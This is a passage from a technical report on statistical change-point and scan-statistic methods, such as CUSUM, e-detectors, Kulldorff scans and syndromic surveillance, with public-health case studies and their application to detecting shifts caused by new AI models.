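The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) estimates the current level by giving older months less and less weight. With *λ* = 0.2 and an alarm once the average is about 0.98 standard deviations from the baseline, it performs almost the same as the two-sided CUSUM with *h* = 5. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 periods to a false alarm and 10.4 periods to detect a shift of one standard deviation for both methods, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of taste.

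The generalized likelihood ratio, or GLR, searches over the size of the shift as well as its date. For a normal series and an upward shift, the statistic is the largest value, over all starting months *s* with a positive sum, of

(z_s + … + z_t)² / (2 · (t − s + 1))

In the eight invented months, the GLR's maximum is 4.76, again with a start in month 4 and an estimated shift of 1.38. This is higher than the CUSUM's 4.4, but the GLR also needs a higher threshold because searching more possibilities turns up more accidental patterns. The GLR has no simple recursion, so the computation grows as data accumulate, and analysts of fast data streams have to limit the search to a recent window. Monthly data don't require this, since ten years contain only 7,260 pairs of start and end months. A GLR is probably the better default when nobody knows how strongly AI might affect a series.

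The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates, where the CUSUM keeps only the largest:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) · f₁(z_t)/f₀(z_t)

With an alarm threshold of *A*, false alarms are on average at least *A* periods apart. In the example, *R* reaches 253 by month 8. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that CUSUM detects a change faster than Shiryaev–Roberts when the change comes soon after monitoring starts, but more slowly when it comes late.

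A related formula by Albert Shiryaev uses a prior probability *ρ* that a change begins in any given period. It divides the right-hand side by 1 − *ρ*, and the probability that a change has already happened is then *ρR*/(1 + *ρR*). With *ρ* = 2% a month, this probability is 85% after the eighth month. This is the probability that the number of reports has shifted for any reason, so the probability of a capability jump must be lower.

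Sometimes the analyst knows when a shift is likely, for example when a company announces a major model. The analyst can then restart the CUSUM at *h*/2 instead of zero. For the two-sided chart with *h* = 5, this head start cuts the detection delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 periods to 6.4, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430. The gain applies only if the effect begins soon after the restart, and in many series it would not.

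### Charts for counts

Many of the relevant series count events, and small counts do not follow a normal distribution. If serious incidents occur independently at an average of four a month, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of 2. A Shewhart limit three standard deviations above the mean is 10 incidents. The count exceeds this limit by chance in 0.28% of months, about twice as often as it would under a normal distribution.

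The likelihood ratio supplies the correct chart. For a rise from a mean of *λ₀* to *λ₁*, one adds up the raw counts *x_t* minus an allowance:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k),     k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀)

For a rise from four incidents to six, *k* is 4.93.

Real counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows (overdispersion), for example because one researcher may submit 60 vulnerabilities in a single day. A chart that ignores this can raise far too many false alarms. Bourazas takes a CUSUM designed to average 200 periods between false alarms and applies it to data with four times the assumed variance. The average falls to about 15 periods.

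The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is *μ* + *μ*²/*r*. A small *r* means strong overdispersion. If *r* stays the same before and after the change, each event adds

w = ln[μ₁(r + μ₀) / (μ₀(r + μ₁))]

to the log-likelihood ratio, and the allowance is *k* = *r* · ln[(*r* + *μ₁*)/(*r* + *μ₀*)] / *w*. Take a rise from 100 reports a month to 120. The Poisson chart has *k* = 109.7 and *w* = 0.182. If the true variance is 400 instead of 100, *r* is about 33, and the negative binomial chart has *k* = 109.5 and *w* = 0.043. The allowance hardly moves, but each additional report is less than a quarter as much evidence, so the threshold on the raw sum has to be about four times as high. At one false alarm in ten years, the delay grows from a little over two months to more than six.

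### Guarantees without a known distribution

All of these charts need a formula for the data before the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a method that needs much less. An e-detector is a quantity *M*, never negative, with the property that

E[M_T] ≤ E[T]

for every stopping rule *T* as long as nothing has changed. It has to hold for every distribution that the analyst considers possible before a change. If the alarm comes when *M* reaches *A*, then *M* is at least *A* at that moment, and the mean time to a false alarm must be at least *A* too.

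Betting gives a way to construct one. Suppose a series always lies between 0 and 1 and its expected value is at most *m* when nothing has changed. Each month a gambler adds one dollar to the winnings so far and bets everything that the next value *x* will be above *m*:

M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1) · (1 + c · (x_t − m)),     0 ≤ c ≤ 1/m

If nothing has changed, the bet is fair at best, so after *t* months the gambler has put in *t* dollars and can expect to hold no more than that. A fortune of 120 dollars is unlikely unless the level has risen. An alarm set at 120 dollars gives at least 120 months between false alarms on average, whatever the shape and variance of the data.

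Shin and colleagues tested their e-detector on the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game. They assumed only that no difference exceeds 80 points and that the team's average was at most −1 before a change. With a threshold that guarantees at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the e-detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. An analyst can cover improvements of unknown size by averaging several e-detectors with different settings. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the average is also an e-detector.

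An average run length can hide a high chance of an early false alarm. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm in the first month half the time and otherwise waits twenty years has an average run length of about ten years. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on false alarms by a fixed date. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), a threshold of *A* also keeps the chance of a false alarm within *m* periods to at most *m*/*A*. With monthly data and *A* = 120, that limit is 10% for the first year.

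The guarantee makes the alarm slower. The ordinary CUSUM shows roughly how much delay this can add, because it has its own simple guarantee that, for *δ* = 1, the mean time between false alarms is at least *e*^*h*. Guaranteeing 335 months this way would require an *h* of 5.8, although 4 is actually enough. The delay would then be 12 months instead of 8. For a series that nobody can model well, the longer delay may still be worth accepting.

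### When the baseline is wrong

The run lengths in the table are also calculated as if the analyst knows the baseline exactly. In practice the analyst has to estimate it. With 16 months of past data, the typical error is a quarter of a standard deviation, and about one estimate in three will be off by more. According to SAS's figures, a baseline that is a quarter of a standard deviation too low reduces the time between false alarms from 335 periods to 77 at *h* = 4, and from 931 to 142 at *h* = 5. If it is too high by the same amount, a true shift of one standard deviation takes 13 periods to detect instead of 8. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of a standard deviation takes 100 months of stable data, and few series that AI might affect have been stable for eight years.

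Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighboring values to resemble each other, causes similar problems. If a high month tends to follow a high month, chance produces long runs that look like a shift. Bourazas gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between successive periods cuts the time between false alarms from 200 periods to 38. The standard remedy is to predict each value from the previous ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors. But after a lasting shift, the predictions soon adapt to the new level. With a correlation of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation leaves only about 0.58 standard deviations in the later errors, which roughly doubles the detection delay. Autocorrelation can affect e-detectors too, because their bet is fair only if the expected value stays at or below *m* given everything observed so far, and after a high month it may not.

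Growth is the hardest problem for AI-related data. A count that doubles every year rises by about 6% a month. If its random scatter is 10%, a fixed baseline is more than one standard deviation too low after two months, and the resulting alarm reflects only growth that was already known. Taking logarithms turns steady exponential growth into a straight line, which the analyst can fit and subtract. But any error in the fitted slope makes the baseline less accurate over time. For a line fitted to 24 months of data with independent scatter, the typical error of the baseline a year later is about 0.7 standard deviations, nearly as large as the shift the analyst is trying to detect.

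Refitting the line every month keeps this error small, but it also absorbs the change. If the baseline is the average of the last 24 months, then a year after a jump half of those months are at the new level, and the apparent excess has halved. Disease-surveillance algorithms involve the same trade-off. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall) treats maintenance as a separate phase, after the set-up, implementation and use of a chart. For AI data this phase would hardly ever end. It makes sense to choose *h* by simulating series with realistic growth, autocorrelation and overdispersion, because the published tables will usually understate the false-alarm rate.

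### Finding a break in hindsight

Online detection means deciding each month whether a shift has occurred, using only the data available so far. Epoch AI's search for a break in its capabilities index was retrospective. It looked for a change in trend in a complete data set, which is easier. With twelve months on either side of a known date, a shift of one standard deviation is about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, which is fairly clear evidence. If the date is unknown, stronger evidence is needed, but the analyst can still use all the later months.

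Online detection also repeats the test every month. A 5% chance of a false alarm is acceptable for a single test, but a test repeated monthly on fresh, independent data would raise a false alarm every 20 months on average. An analyst therefore can't rerun a hindsight test each month at its usual threshold.

The two methods work well in sequence because a CUSUM alarm can prompt a retrospective analysis, which gives a better estimate of the date and size of the change. Finding a break in hindsight is weak evidence that a monitor would have caught it in time. Agencies revise their figures, and researchers may have picked the series because they already knew about the break. A fair test replays the series month by month, using the figures available at the time, and counts alarms both before and after the break.

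## Searching for local clusters: scan statistics

A CUSUM on a national total can miss a jump that first affects one occupation, region, software product or type of fraud. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 fraud reports a month, spread evenly over 25 types, or about 40 of each. A new AI model makes one type easier to commit, and its reports rise to 60. That increase is more than three standard deviations for that type, but the total rises only to 1,020, which is well within its standard deviation of about 32.

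The analyst doesn't know in advance where an increase will appear. A separate chart for each type would help, but the increase might affect three related types, or one type in one region, and each additional chart adds false alarms. A scan statistic replaces these charts with a single test that searches many groups, places and periods for the most surprising excess of events, and corrects for the size of the search.

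### Kulldorff's method

The statistician Martin Kulldorff published the best-known version in 1997. The analyst first lists the candidate windows, which are the groups of places or categories that might contain a cluster. On a map, these are usually circles of every size around every location. Even the map of 245 US counties in *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* (Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff, 2010) can have tens of thousands of windows.

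Each window has an expected count *E*, which is its normal share of all *C* events. For diseases, this is often its share of the population. If the window contains *c* events and *c* is larger than *E*, its score is the log-likelihood ratio

c · ln(c/E) + (C − c) · ln((C − c)/(C − E))

Otherwise the score is zero. The formula compares two explanations of where the events fell. Under the first, each event had probability *E*/*C* of falling inside the window. Under the second, that probability was *c*/*C*. The scan statistic is the highest score of any window.

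The fraud type with 60 reports instead of 40 scores

60 · ln(60/40) + 940 · ln(940/960) = 24.3 − 19.8 = 4.5

If the analyst had chosen this type beforehand, the result would be clearly significant. Counts of 60 or more occur by chance only 0.15% of the time, and 51 would have been enough at the usual 5% level. Across all 25 types, the probability that at least one reaches 60 by chance is still below 4%. But among 1,000 windows with 40 expected reports each, an average of 1.5 reach 60 by chance. If those windows were independent, one of them would need 67 reports to be significant at the 5% level.

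In practice the windows overlap, since a large circle contains all the events of the smaller ones inside it. A thousand windows therefore amount to fewer than a thousand independent tests, and there is no simple formula for how many. Kulldorff solves this with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer creates, say, 999 artificial data sets by distributing the same number of events at random according to the expected shares. It searches all the windows in each data set and records the highest score. If the highest score in the real data ranks *r*th from the top among all 1,000, the p-value is *r*/1,000.

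This works because, without a cluster, the real data are one more random data set, so every rank is equally likely. The artificial data went through the same search, so the p-value already accounts for the number of windows and their overlap.

With 999 simulations the p-value can't be lower than 0.001. Abrams and colleagues found a shortcut for smaller values, based on the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities. If the 999 highest scores have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then a real score of *x* has

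p ≈ 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),     β = 0.78·s,     μ = m − 0.577·β

In their tests, this gave reliable p-values down to about 0.00001. Counting ranks would have required more than 99,999 simulations for the same precision.

### Scanning as new data arrive

For early warning, each window also has a length in time and must end at the present. A circular window on a map becomes a cylinder, with the circle as its base and the number of days as its height. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) used circles of up to 5 km and periods of one to seven days for New York's emergency-room data. Short windows detect a sharp rise quickly, and long ones can collect enough evidence to detect a gradual rise.

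The expected counts are harder to obtain, because nobody knows how many people would normally use a given hospital. Kulldorff and colleagues tried using the count from a week earlier as the expected count for a year of diarrhea visits. They got at least one "significant" cluster on all 365 days, because the earlier count is itself partly random.

Their permutation method needs no population data. It calculates the expected count from the events themselves:

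E = (all events in the category) × (all events in the period) / (all events)

Suppose the fraud agency received 10,000 reports over a year, of which 400 involved cloned voices and 1,000 arrived in the latest month. The expected number of cloned-voice reports in that month is 400 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 40. Each simulation shuffles the dates among the reports, which leaves the total for each category and each month unchanged.

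This suits AI-related data because growth common to all categories cancels out. If reports of every kind double, the expected count for cloned voices doubles too. The analyst no longer has to forecast the total, which was the hardest problem with a CUSUM. But the method still assumes that each category's share stays constant when nothing has happened, so a type of fraud that has been gaining share for years will eventually raise an alarm.

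Health departments often state the result as a recurrence interval, the period in which one signal at least as strong would be expected by chance. For a daily analysis, the interval is 1/*p* days, so a p-value of 0.002 corresponds to one false signal every 500 days. For a monthly analysis, the same p-value corresponds to one every 500 months, or about 42 years. False signals tend to come in runs because successive windows share most of their data.

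These intervals can be far too optimistic. Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, checked them on real health data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In drug and thermometer sales, 11% to 57% of days were significant at the 5% level, depending on the method. These sales varied more than the simulations assumed. Shuffling dates doesn't solve this problem when events arrive in batches. Neill recommends comparing today's score with past days' scores instead of simulated ones. That requires a long, stable history, which most AI-related series lack.

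### Legionnaires' disease in New York and ten other areas

New York City has run a daily permutation scan of laboratory-reported diseases since 2014. On Friday 17 July 2015, the scan flagged eight cases of legionellosis, a bacterial lung infection, within eight days around the South Bronx, with a recurrence interval of 500 days. According to Greene, Peterson and colleagues (2016), in *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City, New York, USA*, no person had noticed the cluster yet. Staff investigating individual cases noticed an increase on Monday 20 July, and a nurse in the area called the next day. The cluster became the second-largest US outbreak of community-acquired legionellosis, and investigators traced it to a cooling tower.

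New York had about 434 cases a year, so eight cases in eight days was ordinary for the city as a whole, and only the location was unusual. The scan detected the cluster three days before the staff did, but only one of those was a working day.

A strong signal can also have a trivial cause. In April 2015 the same system flagged a cluster of six cases of giardiasis, an intestinal infection, in the Bronx. The cluster had a recurrence interval of 1,000 days, but the six patients lived in one household and had caught the parasite while traveling abroad. Faulty data can also produce signals, as when Kulldorff and colleagues first ran their method and several highly significant clusters appeared only because some hospitals had sent incomplete files.

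The same method failed to detect known clusters of Legionnaires' disease elsewhere. Edens, Alden and colleagues (2019), in *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires’ disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015*, simulated daily monitoring in ten US areas. The scan produced 39 signals at the 5% level, and none matched any of the 36 clusters that health departments had found by other means. Chance alone would produce about 73 significant days in a single area over the four simulated years, so all 39 signals could be false. Edens and colleagues could not investigate the signals, so they could not rule out that some were real.

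The scan could not have detected 19 of the 36 clusters. In 14, the patients had caught the disease while traveling, so their home addresses were not close together, and the other five lasted longer than the scan's maximum window of 90 days. Most of the clusters were also tiny, with a median of two cases. The Bronx outbreak, by contrast, was large, fast and concentrated near the patients' homes. Results in New Jersey were mixed. *Development and Evaluation of Statewide Prospective Spatiotemporal Legionellosis Cluster Surveillance, New Jersey* (Gleason and Ross, 2022) reports three community clusters that led to investigations and several smaller ones for which nobody found a common source.

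Edens and colleagues knew where the patients lived, but often needed to know where they had been exposed. Similarly, in AI data, a fraud victim's address is easy to record but has little to do with which model the fraudster used.

### Searching any combination of categories

A jump may affect several categories that are not neighbors on any map. With 40 categories there are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, too many to check one by one. Daniel Neill showed in 2012 that for many scoring formulas, including the usual ones for counts, checking 40 of these combinations is enough. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) describes the procedure, which sorts the categories by priority and then scores the first one, the first two, the first three and so on. For counts, the priority is the ratio of observed to expected events.

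The invented example below uses a simpler score that ignores events outside the window, *c* · ln(*c*/*E*) + *E* − *c*:

| Fraud type | Observed | Expected | Ratio | Score of this type and all above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | 18 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Fake invoices | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Fake job offers | 22 | 20 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Fake rentals | 27 | 30 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

The best combination is the first two types. None of the eleven combinations the procedure skipped can score higher, because replacing a type with one that has a higher ratio never lowers the score.

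The search can also cover several data streams at once, such as police reports, bank complaints and insurance claims. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* explains that the 2017 review's exact search remains fast if there are few places or few streams. If there are many of both, the algorithm tries random starting points and might miss the best combination.

Fast computation doesn't solve the statistical problem of searching many combinations. A search through a trillion combinations finds higher scores by chance than a search through 40 single categories, so a real cluster has to be stronger to stand out. According to *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021), searching many locations reduces detection power, but not knowing the width of the window (here, the length of the period) reduces it only a little more if the thresholds are set properly. An analyst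 of AI data should therefore limit which categories to combine, but has more freedom in choosing how far back to look.

### What replaces distance

The formula also works on non-geographic data. *Machine Learning for Drug Overdose Surveillance* (2017) describes a scan over victims' characteristics, such as sex and age group. For AI, each window should group categories that a single jump would affect together, and the analyst has to define the windows before looking at the data.

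A hierarchy is the simplest choice. *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003) used a hierarchy of occupations to find those with unusually many deaths from silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Each branch, from a single occupation to a broad group, is a window. Most later uses are medical. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 publications and counted 31 applied studies, 26 of them on drug or vaccine safety.

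New York has used the family tree of coronavirus variants in the same way. Greene, Latash and colleagues report in *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* (2025) that the city's weekly scan flagged the variant EG.5.1 on 22 June 2023, with 11 samples where 2.5 were expected. The World Health Organization declared EG.5.1's parent lineage a variant of interest seven weeks later. But in October 2022 the scan detected another group of variants late, because they had been in the city for more than a month before the naming software was updated to include them. New kinds of AI-assisted crime would cause the same problem, since staff would probably file the first cases under "other".

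At least three kinds of similarity could replace distance for AI:

- **Tasks.** A model that writes better might affect translators, paralegals and customer-service staff, who are on separate branches of official job classifications. A network that links occupations with similar tasks would keep them together.
- **Software components.** Products that share a code library share its flaws. A cluster along these links may therefore come from one ordinary bug, while a rise in one type of flaw across unrelated products would be better evidence of a new ability to find such flaws.
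- **Attack techniques.** Grouping incidents by method would bring together victims in different countries and industries, which makes it useful for detecting waves of misuse.

The first two need windows that follow a network instead of a tree. *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection* (Costa and Kulldorff, 2014) developed such windows for diseases that spread along roads. If the links are unknown, an analyst can try to infer them from past events. *Graph Structure Learning from Unlabeled Data for Event Detection* (2017) addresses this problem.

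Vulnerability records are the best candidate for a scan, because they number in the tens of thousands a year and usually name the product and the type of flaw. Unemployment claims are broken down by region and partly by occupation. AI incident reports have detailed categories but few events in each. If 300 incidents a year fall into 20 equal categories, each category averages 1.25 a month, and a category would need six incidents in a month, nearly five times its average, to be significant at the 5% level. Providers' usage records would be large and detailed enough, but they are mostly private.

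### When every category rises at once

Kulldorff and colleagues point out that their method can detect a citywide outbreak only if it starts locally. The effects of a global model release may not start locally. If the release raised fraud by 50% in types that make up half of the 1,000 reports, Kulldorff's score would be about 25, which is very strong evidence. If it raised all types by 50%, the score would be zero, because no type would have gained share.

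Neill measured this weakness by adding simulated outbreaks to the Allegheny County data and allowing one false alarm a month. When outbreaks affected all 88 zip codes in the emergency-room data, Kulldorff's statistic detected only 35% to 40% of them. The simpler score from the table, which compares each window only with its own forecast, detected them all. But in the data on fever medicine sales, Kulldorff's statistic detected small and medium-sized outbreaks more than a day sooner.

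For AI data, the simpler score again requires an accurate forecast of growth. It gives the uniform 50% rise a score of 108 and the single fraud type with 60 reports a score of 4.3. But if the forecast is 10% too low for every type, ordinary growth scores 4.8, more than the real cluster. Combining a permutation scan for local changes with a CUSUM on the total at least keeps this forecasting error out of the search for clusters.

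Releases are sometimes staggered, and their effects are usually uneven. Mythos Preview's lead, for example, was largest in security, so a scan by type of flaw would have had some contrast to detect. When a company releases a model late in the EU, a scan by region can compare countries with and without access. This comparison works only until the model is released there, and it is weaker if people in the EU already use the model through foreign accounts.

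## How syndromic surveillance has performed in public health

Health departments have run detectors of this kind every day for about 25 years, which has produced a long record of how useful their alarms are. The systems reliably pick up large seasonal waves but have rarely been the first to reveal a small outbreak. Most users now value them for tracking events that someone has already noticed.

### From the morning file to an investigation

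The main analysis tool of the US national program is ESSENCE, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed with US Army researchers. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)* (Burkom, Loschen and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Most users feed it emergency-room complaints. Like New York's program, it uses key words to assign each visit to a syndrome, such as gastrointestinal illness, but it gives the words positive and negative weights and adds up the weights.

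ESSENCE compares each count with a baseline from the past few weeks. Several years of data would capture the seasons better, but many of the feeds have been stable for less than a year. The software raises alarms only for high counts, because a low count usually means that a clinic closed or a transmission failed.

To limit chance alarms across its many series, ESSENCE controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alerts among all alerts. The standard procedure sorts the p-values of all *m* series from smallest to largest and reports the first *i*, where *i* is the highest rank with

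p_i ≤ i · q / m

and *q* is the share of false alerts that the user tolerates. With 1,000 series and *q* = 10%, a single unusual series needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less. If ten series are unusual on the same day, 0.001 is enough for each.

In New York, the day's analysis is usually ready by 1 p.m., and an analyst and a physician decide together whether to pursue a signal. *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* (Balter, Weiss and colleagues) describes how staff investigate. They check which hospitals account for the excess, read the patients' ages and complaints, and phone the emergency rooms to ask whether anyone has noticed anything unusual. They also compare other data, such as drug sales. If they are still worried, they request the log of patients since midnight, and then the medical charts. Staff often have too little information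 to start an investigation, so they wait to see whether the signal continues the next day, which shortens the early warning.

Finding the cause of a signal can take much longer than detecting it. On 16 and 17 February 2004, New York's hospitals recorded 1,803 visits for vomiting against a baseline of 1,487, and 942 for diarrhea against 729. The health department sent 20 specimen kits to five clinics and got back samples from ten children, but many of the samples were unusable. Four tested positive for norovirus, a common stomach virus. The results arrived on 24 March, five weeks after the signal, and outbreaks in schools and restaurants had already suggested the same cause.

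### How the baseline is calculated

CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System, or EARS, needs less than two weeks of earlier data. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, give the formulas for its three basic versions, where *Y(t)* is the count on day *t*:

C1(t) = (Y(t) − mean of days t−7 to t−1) / standard deviation of those days
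C2(t) = (Y(t) − mean of days t−9 to t−3) / standard deviation of those days
C3(t) = max(0, C2(t) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−1) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−2) − 1)

C1 and C2 raise an alarm above 3, and C3 above 2. The two-day gap in C2 keeps the first days of an outbreak from raising the baseline. C3 adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeds 1 over three days, so it can detect a moderate rise that lasts. If the baseline stays at 100 with a standard deviation of 10, counts of 118, 119 and 121 give C2 values of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.1, all below the alarm threshold. C3 is 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.1 = 2.8, which is high enough to raise an alarm. The C stands for CUSUM, but C1 and C2 are Shewhart charts with a moving baseline.

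Seven days is very little data for a baseline. If counts are normally distributed, C1 exceeds 3 by chance about once in 65 days, compared with once in 740 days if the baseline is known exactly. C1 also compares a busy Monday with the average of the whole week.

The Farrington method, which English health authorities have used for weekly laboratory reports since the 1990s, relies on several years of history instead. It fits a regression

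log μ_t = θ + β·t + δ_j(t)

where *μ* is the expected count in week *t*, *β* the trend and *δ* the effect of the season. The variance is *φμ*, and a *φ* above 1 allows for overdispersion. The original version used only the weeks around the same date in earlier years. It therefore needed no seasonal term, but it ignored most of the data. The revision by Noufaily and colleagues, usually fitted to five years, divides the year into ten periods with a separate level for each. It also includes a trend whether or not the trend is statistically significant, unless the data are very sparse.

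Past outbreaks in the baseline data raise the expected count, which can hide the next outbreak. The Farrington method fits the model once, then refits it with less weight on weeks that were far above the first fit. The original version reduced the weight of weeks more than about one standard deviation above the fit. Many ordinary weeks exceed that threshold, so the baseline came out too low and the method raised too many alarms. The revised version uses a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations.

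The method then calculates an upper limit *U* from a negative binomial distribution and raises an alarm if

X = (y − μ) / (U − μ) ≥ 1

With 40 expected cases and a limit of 58, a count of 61 gives *X* = 21/18, or 1.17.

Noufaily and colleagues compared these methods with RAMMIE, the daily regression that England's public health agency uses, which adjusts for weekdays, months and public holidays. They simulated 16 types of series, 100 times each, and added outbreaks of four sizes. Specificity is the share of days without an outbreak on which the method raises no alarm:

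| Method | Specificity | Days with a false alarm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Farrington, revised | 98.1% | 7 |
| EARS-NB (a likelihood-ratio chart for counts) | 96.9% | 11 |
| RAMMIE | 95.3% | 17 |
| EARS C1 | 92.2% | 28 |
| EARS C2 | 83.4% | 61 |
| EARS C3 | 81.2% | 69 |

RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the Farrington method and missed fewer of the smallest ones, mainly because it uses daily counts while the other methods used seven-day totals. The totals also make the comparison unfair to C1, C2 and C3, because neighboring totals share six of their seven days. They therefore vary little from one day to the next, and the standard deviation comes out too small. Some of RAMMIE's false alarms occurred during simulated seasonal epidemics, which a health department might well want to know about.

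The English agency analyzes more than 12,000 series a day. Even at a specificity of 98.1%, the best in the table, this would produce about 230 false alarms daily. Staff therefore assess every alarm for risk and act on only a small share.

### Three years of stomach-illness alarms in New York

Balter and colleagues reviewed every vomiting and diarrhea signal from November 2001 to August 2004. Of the 98 citywide signals, 73 fell within the yearly outbreaks of norovirus and rotavirus. Among the other 25, investigators attributed one increase to a real rise in illness, after the August 2003 blackout, when food spoiled in warm refrigerators. Two daily tests at a 1% threshold would produce about 20 signals by chance over that period, so most of the rest were probably noise.

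The system also produced 138 local signals, for single hospitals or zip codes, and staff linked none of them to an outbreak. Some of these clusters may still have been real, since only 20 of all 236 investigations left a written record and emergency rooms rarely test patients with diarrhea.

The system did worse when checked against known outbreaks. In the same period the health department investigated 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks of more than ten people each, reported by doctors, schools and others, and the surveillance system detected none of them. In 36, few or no patients went to an emergency room, and in two, many of the patients were visitors who fell ill after leaving the city. In the remaining 11, patients did go to emergency rooms in New York. Some chose hospitals outside the system, some came over several weeks, and some arrived as a group that a clerk logged as "school incident",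 which the software could not assign to any syndrome.

In one school outbreak, 65 children went to a single hospital that did not yet send data. Analysts later obtained its records and ran the routine tests on them. Six children from one zip code had diarrhea, against a baseline of 0.2. This was highly significant, but staff would probably have ignored it because 24 of the 138 earlier local signals had been larger. Testing school-age children separately would have given a stronger and longer signal, but testing four age groups and three combinations of symptoms every day would have added 296 signals a year.

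Other evaluations are only slightly more favorable. *Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance* covers 29 studies and finds that such systems can be effective, but 24% of the studies were inconclusive. *Syndromic Surveillance—Review on Different Practices' Performance and Added Value for Public Health* (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026) reports that syndromic systems gave warning two to fourteen days before laboratory reports. It puts the sensitivity of emergency-room data at 47% and the specificity at 92%, but these are rough figures from very different studies. *Evaluation Of The Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System* (2022) found that visits for stomach complaints tracked norovirus well but tended to fall when bacterial infections rose. The same series can therefore be a good indicator of one cause and a misleading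 indicator of another with nearly the same symptoms.

### Two pandemics

In the spring of 2009, New York's emergency-room data clearly showed the new H1N1 influenza. At the peak in late May, 14.3% of visits were for flu-like illness, more than twice the peak of the 2012–13 winter season. But the numbers first crossed the epidemic threshold in the last week of April, when laboratories had already identified the virus and the news was covering it heavily. Some of those patients may have come because they were worried. The data were more useful afterwards. Health departments around Washington, DC, for example, used ESSENCE to follow the pandemic through the autumn and compare age groups and neighboring states.

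COVID-19 followed the same order. As Getsova and Rangelova recount, physicians in Wuhan reported a cluster of severe, unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019. The unusual illness of a few patients alerted them while the number of pneumonia cases in the city was still ordinary for winter. Users of ESSENCE later wrote and shared search terms for COVID-like illness to track a disease that was already well known.

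In both instances, specialists examining individual cases came before the counts. The closest counterpart to these specialists in AI is a researcher who tests a new model.

### Google Flu Trends

Google tried to track flu faster by using web searches. CDC's national figures on flu-like illness come from doctors' offices and clinics and arrive one to two weeks late, while search data are a day old. According to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013), Google took the 50 million most common US search queries from 2003 to 2007 and checked how closely each query's weekly frequency followed the CDC figures. It built a model from the 45 queries that matched best and put it online in November 2008.

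Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic within months of its launch. CDC's data showed a clear excess of flu-like illness that spring, but Google's estimates captured only 3% of that excess. Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with data from the pandemic, and it did well that autumn. In the winter of 2012–13, it estimated that 10.6% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness at the peak, but the true figure was 6.1%. It also put the peak three weeks late.

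The original model explained 91% of the weekly variation in the national figures during the years Google used to build it, but only 64% afterwards. For New York, the share fell from 89% to 3%. With 50 million candidate queries and only four winters of data, some queries will match the flu season by accident or because they concern something else that happens in winter, and these won't help detect influenza that arrives in April.

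A genuine link between searches and flu can also change. Olson and colleagues suspect that search habits shifted and that later epidemics differed from earlier ones in timing, place and patients' ages. Heavy news coverage can make healthy people search for flu symptoms too. In the winter of 2012–13, the model's estimates were far too high, but they still explained 90% of the weekly variation because they rose and fell at about the right times. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a signal still has the right scale.

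Google stopped publishing Flu Trends estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the system's bad reputation rests too heavily on one unusual season. That is a fair defense of the method for following ordinary winters, but a weaker one for early warning, which has to work in unusual seasons. A statistical model that infers AI misuse from complaints, searches or job advertisements would have the same weakness, because a famous AI model release changes what people look for and how they describe it.

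### Correcting for reports that have not arrived

Nowcasting is the estimation of a current level before the data are complete. Google Flu Trends did this with a faster substitute. The alternative is to keep the slow series and correct the latest counts for the reports still to come. If a share *F(d)* of all reports usually arrives within *d* days of the event, and *n* have arrived so far, then

estimated total N = n / F(d),     standard error ≈ √(N · (1 − F) / F)

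provided that events occur and arrive independently. If 40% of reports arrive within a week and an agency has 160, it should expect 400 in the end, give or take 24. Without the correction, the latest weeks always seem to show a decline, and a real rise stays hidden until the late reports come in.

The share *F* is hard to estimate from recent events because only those reported quickly are in the database, which makes the average delay look too short. The analyst has to use older events, for which nearly all reports have arrived, or a model that allows for the missing reports. *F* can also change over time. If a new online form raises the one-week share from 40% to 50%, the same 400 events produce 200 early reports instead of 160. An analyst still using 40% would then estimate 500 events, which looks like a sudden rise of 25%.

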